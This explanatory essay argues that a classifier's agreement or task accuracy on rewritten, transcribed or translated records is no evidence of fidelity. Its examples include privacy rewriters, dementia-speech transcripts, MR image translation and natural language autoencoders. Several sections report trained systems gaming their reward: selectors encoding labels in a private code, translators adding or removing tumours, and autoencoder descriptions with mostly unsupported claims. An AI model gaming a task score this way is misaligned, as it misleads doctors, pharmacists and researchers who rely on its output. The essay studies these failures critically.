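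If a model works only from the source, its output can't be more informative than the source to a user who knows how the model works. A model that also consults the patient's file might add something. If agreement is 100%, anyone who has the output can run the classifier on it and obtain the source's label, so the output is at least as informative as the label. Perfect agreement therefore places a source-only model's output somewhere between the bare label and the full source in informativeness. Every output in that range is equally good for a user who needs only the label, but the differences can matter a great deal to a pharmacist who needs the dose.

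The number of bits also doesn't determine which of two outputs is better. QuantEcon compares two experiments that each carry about 0.31 bits. If we think of them as medical tests, the first clears half of the healthy patients with certainty, and the second identifies half of the ill patients with certainty. If half the patients are ill, a doctor who treats anyone with more than a 20% probability of illness benefits only from the first test, because the second never brings the probability below a third. A doctor who treats only patients with a probability above 60% does better with the second.

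All of this assumes a user who knows how the evidence came about and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such a user can't be worse off with more information. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that only certain non-Bayesian updating rules share this guarantee. If half the doses in a set of notes are invented, a pharmacist who knows this will phone the doctor, but one who takes the notes at face value may dispense the wrong dose. That pharmacist would have been better off with a note that gave no dose.

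### The argument from fitness for purpose

Leaving Belgium out of a rewritten review may not be a fault if nobody will ever ask where the frames came from. The most rigorous argument for this view comes from medical imaging research. According to *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (Barrett, Myers and colleagues, 2015), the only rigorous way to define the quality of a medical image is by the medical task it serves. To score an imaging system, researchers must name a task (such as detecting a tumour), an observer (a radiologist or a program) and a group of patients. They then measure how well the observer performs the task with images of those patients.

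The argument is partly practical. Engineers can measure an image's resolution, noise and many other properties, but it is unclear how to combine them into one score. They need one to choose a radiation dose, because a higher dose gives a less noisy image but can harm the patient, and only a benefit to patients can justify the harm. Quality measures unconnected to that benefit don't help them choose.

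Complete fidelity is also impossible. A scanner turns a continuous body into a finite list of numbers, so two bodies can always differ in ways that leave the average measurement unchanged. Barrett and colleagues call these differences null functions. Since every image leaves something out, anyone who asks for fidelity has to specify what should be preserved, and the task provides a principled way to choose.

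*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines*, a 2026 paper, calls task-based assessment the accepted framework for evaluating medical imaging systems. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* notes that generic image-similarity measures do not always reflect how useful an image is for a particular diagnosis. The closest parallel to rewritten text is image-to-image translation, in which a model generates, for example, a synthetic CT scan from a magnetic resonance (MR) scan. In *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) say that, for some applications, testing such images on a downstream task is more appropriate than evaluating the images themselves.

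The argument is persuasive for text datasets with a single use, such as rewritten reviews that a company will use only to measure customers' moods.

But task-based assessment requires more than label agreement. Barrett and colleagues describe six levels for evaluating an imaging system. Diagnostic accuracy is the second, and the higher levels cover effects on diagnosis, treatment, patients' lives and society. At the third level, researchers weight each outcome by its consequences, so a missed cancer can count for more than an unnecessary second test, whereas label agreement counts every mismatch equally.

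Imaging researchers can also estimate the performance of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the data. According to *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds*, no image reconstruction method can improve on this observer's performance with the raw measurements, and comparing that with its performance on the reconstructed image shows how much task-relevant information the reconstruction has lost. An ordinary text classifier, unlike an ideal observer, may rely on a few obvious words and ignore subtler clues, so its labels can stay the same even when a rewrite has destroyed information relevant to its task.

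A text record rarely has just one task. A pharmacist reads a clinical note for the dose, and an insurer reads it for the diagnosis. A colleague copies a sentence from it into a referral, whose reader may not know that a model wrote the sentence. Years later, a researcher may search thousands of notes for a side effect that nobody was looking for when they were written. Even specialists can find it hard to name the right task for a new kind of data, as *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* (Platiša, Van Brantegem and colleagues, 2017) reports for digital images of tissue samples.

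A classifier also has something like null functions. In the six-claim example, they are the drug, dose, allergy, symptom and date, which can all change without affecting the label. Readers can often see that an image is blurred, but they can't tell an invented dose from a real one by looking at it. Imaging is beginning to face the same problem. Dohmen and colleagues note that image-translation models may insert artificial structures, and they say that human readers should validate these methods to ensure patient safety, even though this takes considerable time and money.

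### Which questions a test covers

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to describe which uses of a dataset a test covers. In its setting, a data holder, such as a hospital, generates synthetic records and shares them in place of the real ones. The user wants to run a set of analyses, F_use, on the data. Before releasing it, the holder runs its own set, F_test, on both the real and the synthetic records and measures how much the results differ.

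A common choice for F_test is every table that combines two columns, such as sex by city of birth. If these tables match between the original and synthetic data, the synthetic data preserve the relations between pairs of columns. But the test does not cover questions a user may ask about three columns, such as what share of the people are men born in Paris in 1993.

These analyses concern whole datasets, but the same description fits label agreement, which applies one test function to each record. In the six-claim example, F_test contains only "Does this patient need a follow-up?", while the pharmacist's F_use contains "What is the dose?". If the tester adds a function for each of the other claims, the test becomes a claim-by-claim check. Label agreement is therefore the same kind of test as a full check of fidelity, but with far fewer questions.

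Testing exactly what the user will do would make F_test equal F_use, but Kulynych and colleagues argue that this remedy largely defeats the purpose of synthetic data. If the data holder knows the user's questions and can calculate the answers, it can simply send the answers. Similarly, a company whose partners need only the sentiment of each review can send them the labels without rewriting the reviews. The objection is weaker for text that people will read. A hospital may know exactly which facts a discharge summary must contain and still need to give the patient a readable letter.

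Sometimes a test also limits the errors on questions it doesn't cover. For example, if tables combining a few columns closely match between the original and synthetic data, there is a mathematical bound on how much worse logistic regression, a simple predictive model, can get when trained on the synthetic data. Kulynych and colleagues say such bounds are hard to derive for more complex analyses. Agreement on a follow-up label puts no bound on errors in the dose without further assumptions, since s in the table above can take any value while agreement stays at 98%.

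In *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) also make the intended use part of the design. In their account, whoever generates synthetic data chooses a distribution to draw the records from and a protocol for using them, and tailors both to a particular goal. They warn that generative models often fit the real data imperfectly and can then systematically misrepresent important features of it.

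When data is transformed to protect privacy, the holder can't keep adding questions until the transformed data passes on all of them. If a dataset describes n people, accurate answers to a number of simple questions roughly proportional to n can be enough to reconstruct private details about most of them, even if every record in the shared dataset is artificial. A privacy rewriter therefore has to choose which questions people will be able to answer reliably from the outputs.

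The 2020 US census shows that this can work when the purpose is narrow. The Census Bureau added calibrated noise and preserved a selected set of statistics, including the population counts used to redraw electoral districts. Critics have objected to the method, partly because it affects different groups unevenly, but users can be fairly certain of results within the supported set.

The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records across borders, has a much broader range of intended uses, from epidemiology to drug development. Many of the analyses will be unknown when hospitals share the data. Some vendors say synthetic records can meet this need because researchers can analyse them like real ones. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that no synthetic dataset can guarantee valid answers to such a wide range of questions and also protect privacy. For broad purposes that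 require valid results, they recommend giving researchers controlled access to the real data instead.

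## Rewrites and transcripts that keep the label and lose the content

The clinic notes with six claims were invented, but real rewriters and speech recognisers also produce text that keeps its label while losing much of its content, even when they weren't trained to preserve the label. Sometimes a model can infer the label from context, and some labels are so predictable that almost any text would keep them. In some medical transcripts, the recogniser's mistakes seem to help a classifier reach the right answer.

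### Plausible sentences in place of the originals

PrivFill, the program that rewrote the optician review, uses a language model that guesses missing sentences. Meisenbacher and colleagues removed one sentence from each of a million Wikipedia articles and a million web pages, then trained the model to supply the missing sentence from the surrounding text. Each replacement can have at most 32 tokens.

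PrivFill restores each original sentence before blanking out the next, so the model fills every blank using the original text around it. This keeps the rewrite on topic, but the model writes each new sentence without seeing the other new ones. A fact stated in only one sentence, such as the glasses' Belgian origin, can survive only if the model happens to include it when replacing a different sentence.

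In the first gap of the optician review, the model replaced the thanks to Eyesite and Gene with the purchase of custom frames. It replaced a sentence about where the customer likes to shop for eyewear with the claim about synthetic materials. The review ended with "Simply the best", which the model turned into 25 words of praise for the shop and its products.

On news articles, rewriting of this kind barely lowered the classifier's score. Meisenbacher and colleagues used 3,147 BBC articles in five categories, such as politics and sport, and kept a tenth of them for testing. A classifier trained and tested on the originals had a micro-F1 of 98.52, and one trained and tested on PrivFill's rewrites had 98.20, a difference of about one article in 315. But the rewrites had a ROUGE-L of 0.19 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.51, so they shared many words with the originals but seldom in the same order.

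A faithful paraphrase can also have a low ROUGE-L. But PrivFill can't paraphrase a sentence that its model hasn't seen, so much of the new text is probably invented. Meisenbacher and colleagues did not count the false claims, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

The category is easy to keep because BBC articles average nearly 20 sentences, and most of those sentences indicate the subject. Few are likely to repeat a detail such as a football score.

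PrivFill did much worse on DocNLI, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a given statement. When Meisenbacher and colleagues rewrote the documents and left the statements alone, the classifier's score fell from 86.9 to 73.4. Guessing would give about 50. This label depends on what the document claims, so invented sentences are more likely to change the answer. Even so, the score is a poor guide to how much content survived. DP-BART, another rewriting program, adds random noise to a model's internal representation of a text before turning it back into words. It scored 75.1, although the embedding similarity between its rewrites and the originals was only 0.18, compared with 0.70 for PrivFill.

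Meisenbacher and colleagues did not verify the rewrites, because they do not consider factual accuracy a goal of privacy rewriting, but they advise caution in releasing such data. They also cite earlier experiments in which people had difficulty telling which passages a model had filled in, so readers without the source can't be expected to catch the inventions. The rewrites lost content but did not make the writers anonymous. A classifier trained on PrivFill's rewrites of Yelp reviews still scored 67 at identifying which of ten people had written each review, compared with 96 on the originals.

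### Labels that almost any text would keep

The sentiment test on those Yelp reviews has a different problem, because a program that always answers "positive" scores 93.53%. The classifier trained on the original reviews scored 95.03% on them, which is only 26 more correct answers out of 1,730. For five of the six sets of rewrites produced with random noise, accuracy was between 93.49% and 93.60%, about the same as always answering "positive". Even a rewriter that turned every complaint into praise would lower accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

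The paper's table seems to mix two measures when it puts even the originals 1.32 points below majority-class guessing. The classifier's scores are in effect accuracies, but the appendix gives the guesser's F1 for the positive label, 96.65. (Subtracting that from the originals' 95.03 gives −1.62, so there may also be an arithmetic slip.) If both are scored by accuracy, the originals are 1.5 points above guessing. That range is still too narrow to tell good rewrites from bad ones, and PrivFill's versions without noise fall inside it, at 93.95% to 94.37%.

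A rewriter that looks harmless on Yelp can destroy a dataset with more varied labels. DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase a text while choosing its words partly at random. At the noisier of the two settings that Meisenbacher and colleagues tried, accuracy on Yelp was 93.52%, a drop of only 1.5 points. On the BBC articles, it was 29.31%, barely above the 26.5% from always answering "politics". The BBC rewrites had a ROUGE-1 of 0.04, so they shared almost no words with the originals.

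Balanced labels do not always solve this. Many researchers who try to detect dementia from speech use recordings from the 2020 ADReSS challenge, in which 156 people describe a drawing of a boy stealing cookies while a sink overflows. Half of the speakers have Alzheimer's disease, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, reached up to 73% accuracy using only word count and age.

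They report this briefly, as a supplementary experiment, but it matters for anyone who uses such a classifier to judge transcripts. If a program replaced every word of a transcript with "blah", the word count would not change, and a classifier that relies on it could still be right about nearly three quarters of the speakers. People tend to say less as dementia progresses, so the length of a description is evidence about the speaker's health, but it is not evidence that the transcript is correct.

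### Transcription errors that point to the diagnosis

Automatic transcripts of the ADReSS recordings contain many errors, but researchers noticed some years ago that these errors often made little difference to detecting Alzheimer's disease. Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They trained a classifier on manual transcripts and ran it on manual and automatic transcripts of the 48 test recordings. The automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 33.9%, yet the classifier correctly classified 42 of the 48 people from either kind of transcript.

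The classifier gave the same answer for 40 of the 48 people. Seven of the eight answers that changed went from "healthy" to "Alzheimer's". With automatic transcripts, the classifier missed one patient instead of four, but wrongly flagged five healthy people instead of two. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so it hides a change that a clinic might care a great deal about.

Kang and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy mainly to which words the recogniser got wrong. In the 40 recordings whose classification did not change, the error rate was only 14.3% for words connected with the drawing, such as "cookie" and "sink". These picture words accounted for 9% of all errors, while common function words accounted for 60%. Healthy speakers used about twice as many picture words as patients did. When Kang and colleagues deleted picture words from the manual transcripts, the classifier's average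 prediction moved from "healthy" towards "Alzheimer's", and it crossed into "Alzheimer's" once about 70% of them were gone. Deleting function words also moved the prediction towards "Alzheimer's", but not far enough to cross.

An error that doesn't change this classifier's answer can still matter to a reader. For example, Kang and colleagues' list of function words includes "not", so the classifier may give the same answer when a "not" is dropped.

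Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, went further and found that some automatic transcripts were better than manual ones for detecting Alzheimer's disease. They ran 18 speech recognisers, each as released and again after fine-tuning on other recordings from the same archive, which produced 36 sets of transcripts. They tried three detection methods on each set. One used 35 measurements of the text, such as word count and sentence length, another used embeddings from the language model BERT, and the third combined the two. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs for the manual transcripts and four of the automatic sets. Whisper is a speech recogniser from OpenAI.

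| Transcripts | Word error rate | Text measurements | Embeddings | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | (reference) | 79.17% | 81.67% | 80.42% |
| Whisper large v2, fine-tuned | 28.65% | 85.42% | 84.58% | 80.42% |
| Whisper medium, as released | 45.70% | 85.42% | 81.67% | 79.58% |
| Whisper large v3, fine-tuned | 26.36% | 77.08% | 79.17% | 80.00% |
| wav2vec2 base-100h, as released | 68.55% | 72.92% | 74.17% | 72.08% |

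Word error rate predicts these scores poorly. Whisper medium's transcripts had an error rate of nearly one half and still tied for the best result when text measurements were used. The fine-tuned Whisper large v3 transcripts had the lowest error rate of all 36 sets but did worse than the manual transcripts with every method. Even the wav2vec2 transcripts, with an error rate of more than two thirds, did about as well as Braun and colleagues did with word count and age.

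Liu and colleagues suggest that speech recognisers make different errors with patients than with healthy speakers, and that a classifier can use the difference. They found that patients' automatic transcripts had fewer words, shorter sentences, and higher rates of filler words and repetitions than the manual ones. This makes sense if patients pronounce some words indistinctly and the recogniser skips them. A patient who said little then appears to have said even less, which exaggerates a symptom the classifier already looks for. But a doctor reading the transcript would miss part of what the patient said.

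If this explanation is right, corruption can raise a task metric as well as leave it unchanged. But the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues identified the text measurements that most influenced their best classifiers and compared those measurements between groups. They did not correct the suspected errors one kind at a time to see whether the advantage disappeared.

Braun and colleagues found some independent evidence that errors depend on the speaker's health. They ran Whisper on recordings of 158 German patients taking a standard memory and attention test. When patients recalled objects they had just seen, the word error rate was 35% for those without cognitive impairment and 46% for those with dementia. The pattern reversed when they had to name a sequence of letters as fast as possible, with a rate of 63% for patients with dementia and 105% for those without impairment. The patients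 without impairment spoke quickly and caused Whisper to produce repetitions that nobody had said, and the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. A classifier that learned to associate garbled transcripts with dementia in the first task would be misled in the second.

An overall figure hid the damage in the letter task as well. Automatic scores based on Whisper's transcripts correlated with experts' scores at 0.74 across all patients, but at only 0.18 among those without impairment. Someone screening for early dementia would need reliable scores for that group.

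### How little 48 people can show

Transcripts from the fine-tuned Whisper large v2 scored 85.42% against 79.17% for manual transcripts, a difference of three people out of 48. If the two sets of transcripts led to different results only for those three people, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals for 38 and 41 correct answers out of 48 are roughly 66–88% and 73–93%. Averaging over ten training runs makes each score less dependent on luck in training, but the sample is still only 48 people.

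The winner was also chosen after the results were known. With 36 sets of transcripts and three methods, some combinations would probably beat the manual transcripts by chance. With text measurements, 10 of the 36 automatic sets did better than the manual transcripts, 25 did worse and one tied. With the combined method, the fine-tuned Whisper large v2 only tied with the manual transcripts. Transcription errors therefore do not seem to help in general.

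Kang and colleagues tested on the same 48 people, so their results are not an independent replication. Seven of the eight changed answers shifted towards "Alzheimer's", which is suggestive, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. Liu and colleagues also had a voice-cloning model read the transcripts aloud and tried to detect the disease from the resulting speech. Some automatic transcripts again did better than manual ones, but the speakers were the same.

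A transcript can have an error rate of 30% or more and still give a classifier roughly the same accuracy as a manual transcript. The classifier's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the words are right, whether or not the errors help classification.

### How recent rewriting studies measure usefulness

Researchers who build privacy rewriters still report task metrics in 2026, but some now add similarity scores, ratings by a judge model or surveys, which catch some of what the labels miss.

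Li and colleagues rewrite student forum posts without showing the original to the model that writes the final version. That model gets a bulleted summary, a template of the post with its academic content blanked out, and examples by other students with a similar style. It writes five versions, and a program picks the one whose style is closest to a slightly randomised average. If the summary leaves out a detail, the model usually has to omit it or make something up.

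Training a classifier on these rewrites instead of the originals lowered its score by 1.8 points on the thinking-level task, 0.3 on confusion and 0.1 on subject. The subject label barely distinguished between rewriting methods. Six of the seven methods that Li and colleagues compared stayed within 0.3 points of the originals on subject, including one that lost 9.3 points on confusion. Subject is like the BBC categories, since the content of almost any sentence reveals it, while confusion shows in tone and phrasing that a rewriter can easily remove. Using several labels therefore helps, provided they depend on different features of the text.

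Li and colleagues checked meaning with embedding similarity and concluded that most of the methods preserved it reasonably well. Their 24 human raters judged style, and preferred the new method's rewrites in 67–71% of comparisons with three rivals. Reading the outputs still showed that rewrites by two of the rival methods often contained leftover placeholders such as "[Your Name]", as though the student had been writing a formal letter. This problem cannot be identified from the accuracy figures.

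In a larger survey, reported in *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues, 2026), 294 participants saw original texts next to three noisy rewrites and chose the most acceptable one based on privacy, readability and how well it preserved the meaning. In their comments, participants tended to put coherent meaning before privacy and objected to rewrites that inverted facts. A sentiment label would not reflect an inverted fact unless the inversion also changed the text's sentiment.

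Participants in the survey had to choose one of the three even if all were bad, and some described their choice as picking the lesser evil. The survey therefore ranks the three but doesn't show whether the top choice was faithful to the source. Agreement between participants was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.21.

In the same study, embedding similarity for ordinary DP-BART fell from 0.67 at the least noisy setting to 0.31 at the noisiest, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 87.6%. The researchers then trained DP-BART further on people's choices and on additional preferences from automatic scoring and a language model. At the noisiest setting, this raised average similarity to 0.40 but left accuracy at 87.6%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

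Similarity scores are more sensitive, but they do not show which claims have changed. Judge models can also miss serious losses. The writer of one mental health forum post has obsessive-compulsive disorder and an intellectual disability, and feels like dying. One retrained model's rewrite mentions none of this, describing only someone who is having a difficult time, has to help with work and is struggling with their feelings. A judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, rated the acceptability of this rewrite at 0.90 out of 1 and that of the original post at 0.425. One of the judge's four criteria rewards hiding personal identifiers, which may have lowered the original's score. But another requires the rewrite to keep the core of the story, and this one omits what a moderator would need to see that the writer may be in danger.

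Shorter texts may also have an unfair advantage in coherence scoring. When Meisenbacher and colleagues had another model correct the grammar of DP-BART's outputs, the corrected texts averaged 61% of the length of the originals and often scored higher on coherence than the retrained models' outputs. The researchers suspect the shorter length explains the higher scores. If so, a rewriter can improve its score by leaving out content.

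*STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on task metrics. Its method adds noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest to the result. The paper reports how accurately classifiers rate altered Yelp reviews and sort altered news articles by topic, and how similar GPT-4's answers about altered passages are to the correct answers. Classifiers sorted 92% of the original news articles correctly and between 54% and 80% of the altered ones, depending on the amount of noise. Tian and colleagues used embedding similarity between original and altered passages to tune one setting, but did not check individual claims.

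Tian and colleagues also add the least noise to words that are relevant to the task and not sensitive, and more to other words. In a news article being sorted by topic, "election" might stay unchanged while the turnout figure changes. The topic classifier's accuracy then mostly reflects the words their method was designed to protect.

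## Transformations trained to score well on the task

Most of the rewriters and speech recognisers described so far were not trained on the task scores that researchers later reported. A developer can train on such a score by having one model transform the records and another, the reader, attempt the task with the outputs. Training rewards the first model whenever the reader succeeds. This raises the score, but it can also widen the gap between the score and fidelity.

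Training rewards the model for writing anything that helps the reader, whether or not it is true. In the six-claim example, a model rewarded for preserving the follow-up label would score well by writing "We will see her again in two weeks" in every note that calls for a follow-up, even if nobody had mentioned two weeks. If the reader is learning at the same time, training can also produce a private code between the two. The model might add a penicillin allergy to each of these notes, and the reader would learn to treat the allergy as a sign that the note calls for a follow-up. The score would be perfect, but a doctor would read about allergies that the patients do not have.

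### Explanations that encode the answer

Codes like this have appeared in programs that explain a classifier's decisions by highlighting the parts of the input that matter. In one common design, a selector picks a few pixels of an image (or a few words of a text), and a predictor predicts the label from those alone. Developers train the two together, assuming that the predictor can succeed only if the selector picks informative pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can instead predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of pixels.

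*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two coins each show 0 or 1, and the label is their total. The selector sees both coins and shows the predictor one of them or neither.

| First coin | Second coin | What the predictor sees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first coin is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second coin is 1 | 1 |
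| 1 | 0 | The second coin is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each display goes with only one total, so the predictor can learn to be right every time without ever seeing both coins. Nothing it sees is false. But a newcomer who doesn't know the code and is shown that the first coin is 1 can conclude only that the total is 1 or 2. A newcomer who is shown nothing would guess 1, the most common total, and be wrong. Across the four cases, a newcomer who picks at random between equally likely totals is right 37.5% of the time.

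Jethani and colleagues found the same thing when they trained the L2X method on images of handwritten digits. L2X gave its predictor only one pixel per image, yet the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. One pixel contains very little information about the digit, but L2X could encode the digit in its choice of pixel, since each image has 784 positions and there are only ten digits.

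Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, tests the selector's choices on a new predictor trained without the selector. They train this predictor on images in which a random half of the pixels are hidden, so it learns what any set of pixels reveals about the digit but cannot learn the code. With L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve. They also trained a selector against a predictor of this kind from the start. That method, REAL-X, scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X.

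They repeated the test on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. Accuracy for three selectors trained jointly with their predictors fell from at least 73% to 52–54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08.

Retraining the predictor on the selector's choices would not have exposed the code, because the new predictor would have learned it too. Similarly, a private code can go unnoticed when researchers both train and test a classifier on transformed records, just as the change from rugby to cricket went unnoticed.

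EVAL-X can also give high scores to explanations that use nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a trick for film reviews that picks words by how strongly they are associated with that label. With ten words per review, these selections scored 83.7% under EVAL-X. An outside reader can expose a code that only the trained pair understands, but it can't expose evidence chosen to suggest an answer, because a word like "superb" suggests praise to everyone. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selection leaks no extra information only if its probability depends solely on the values it reveals. Their method meets this condition by revealing features one step at a time and basing each choice only on what it has already revealed.

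### Tumours added and removed

Unlike L2X, which showed only real pixels, image translation can invent content. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to turn one type of MR image (FLAIR) into another (T1). One of the methods, CycleGAN, trains the translator against a second network that learns to distinguish translated images from real T1 images. The translator is rewarded when the second network mistakes its outputs for real images, so those outputs come to resemble the collection of real images as a whole. If that collection contains only healthy brains, a tumour makes a translated image easy to detect, and the translator learns to remove it.

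Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of translator on T1 collections with 11 different shares of tumour images, from 0% to 100%, which made 33 models. They then translated 300 new images with each model and used a classifier in place of a doctor to look for tumours in the translations. The larger the share of tumour images in CycleGAN's T1 collection, the more of its translations appeared to show tumours, although the 300 source images were the same each time. A simpler translator, trained to match the correct T1 image pixel by pixel, was affected least. It failed mainly when its training images contained no tumours.

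CycleGAN is also trained on round trips, in which a second translator must turn the T1 image back into the original. A successful round trip does not guarantee a correct translation, because the T1 image can contain hidden information that the second translator uses to reconstruct the original. A good round-trip score is therefore weaker evidence of a correct translation when the model was trained on round trips.

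The classifier was only 80% accurate, and Cohen and colleagues call their opening example a caricature, but some of their supplementary images illustrate the problem with label agreement. In two cases, the source image had a tumour and the classifier found one in all 33 translations, yet the tumour seemed to disappear in some translations and grow in others. Cohen and colleagues advise against letting doctors interpret such images without tools to verify the translation, but they do not object to using them as extra training data for a classifier.

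### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, also train on a round trip, from activation to text and back. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, rebuilds the activation from that description.

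1. Run a passage through the original model, which stays fixed, and record its activation h at one position.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description z back into an activation ĥ(z).
4. Reward the verbaliser with −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², so that descriptions with a smaller rebuilding error become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its next attempts land closer to h.

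Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They divide the rebuilding error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract that ratio from one. An FVE of 1 means the rebuilding is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some of their early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE rose. They now start by training both halves on summaries of the passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

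Nobody can read an activation directly, so researchers check a description of one against the passage the model was processing. This tests the description's claims about the passage but not its claims about the model's reasoning.

### Correct answers from unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) scored usefulness and truth separately. A judge model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) first saw only the description. It answered twelve kinds of question about the passage, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, and picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. It then received the passage as well, split the description into atomic claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The table gives the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic has released, each for a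 different open model.

| Model described | Questions about the passage | Choice of continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions let the judge pick the right continuation almost every time, yet at least three quarters of their checkable claims had no support in the passage. One passage gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could still tell that the passage is about someone's real name and that a name comes next, which is enough to recognise the continuation.

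Descriptions might score well on such questions by conveying only the topic, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired 1,316 passages with close lookalikes and, for each pair, wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" The judge answers the question twice, once using the description of the correct passage and once using the description of its lookalike. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the judge gives the correct answer in the two cases. If both descriptions say only that someone lent a book, the score is zero.

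During training, the average rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model, so the ratio rose from about 2–3 to about 3–11. Most of the rise came from the judge assigning more probability to the wrong answer when given the lookalike's description. With the right description, the probability of the correct answer rose from about 60–67% to 68–82% (geometric means), compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions therefore carry information specific to their passage, but a reader who relies on them for such a detail will still often be wrong.

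Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models to see how the false claims develop. They scored the descriptions with an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects, such as sentences that contradict each other. Descriptions got worse as reconstruction got better during training. The correlation between FVE and the index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

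Both quantities tend to rise as training continues, so the correlations don't prove that one causes the other. The index also seems to reflect writing quality more than truth. Judging from the published figures, writing defects at least roughly doubled, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found declining writing quality but a flat rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the two studies disagree less than the correlations suggest.

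### Why useful information and false claims coexist

The share of unsupported claims rose by no more than about 11 points under the reconstruction reward and ended at 78–84%, so it must have been around two thirds or higher before that reward was introduced. Much of the invention therefore comes from the first stage of training. Claude was invited to quote examples from the passage when it wrote the summaries. A verbaliser that has learned this style will supply quotations and names even when the activation doesn't contain them.

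The reward does little to remove false claims that are related to the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most harm on average, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. In one example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific work, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention. The title is wrong, but it probably still helps the reconstructor because it points to Korean history. It would also help a judge asked about the topic.

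Lek and colleagues see another weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is an arrow equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "It is horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before, and the description does not increase the reward. More generally, the best achievable reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description, not on how they are spread.

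Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, "It is horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor makes a smaller error and the description gets a higher reward. Flow-NLA adds up these errors over many noise levels, because the description is unnecessary when the copy is nearly clean, and the old problem returns when the copy is pure noise. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard reward on the three retrained models.

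| Model described | Reward | Questions about the passage | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
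| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

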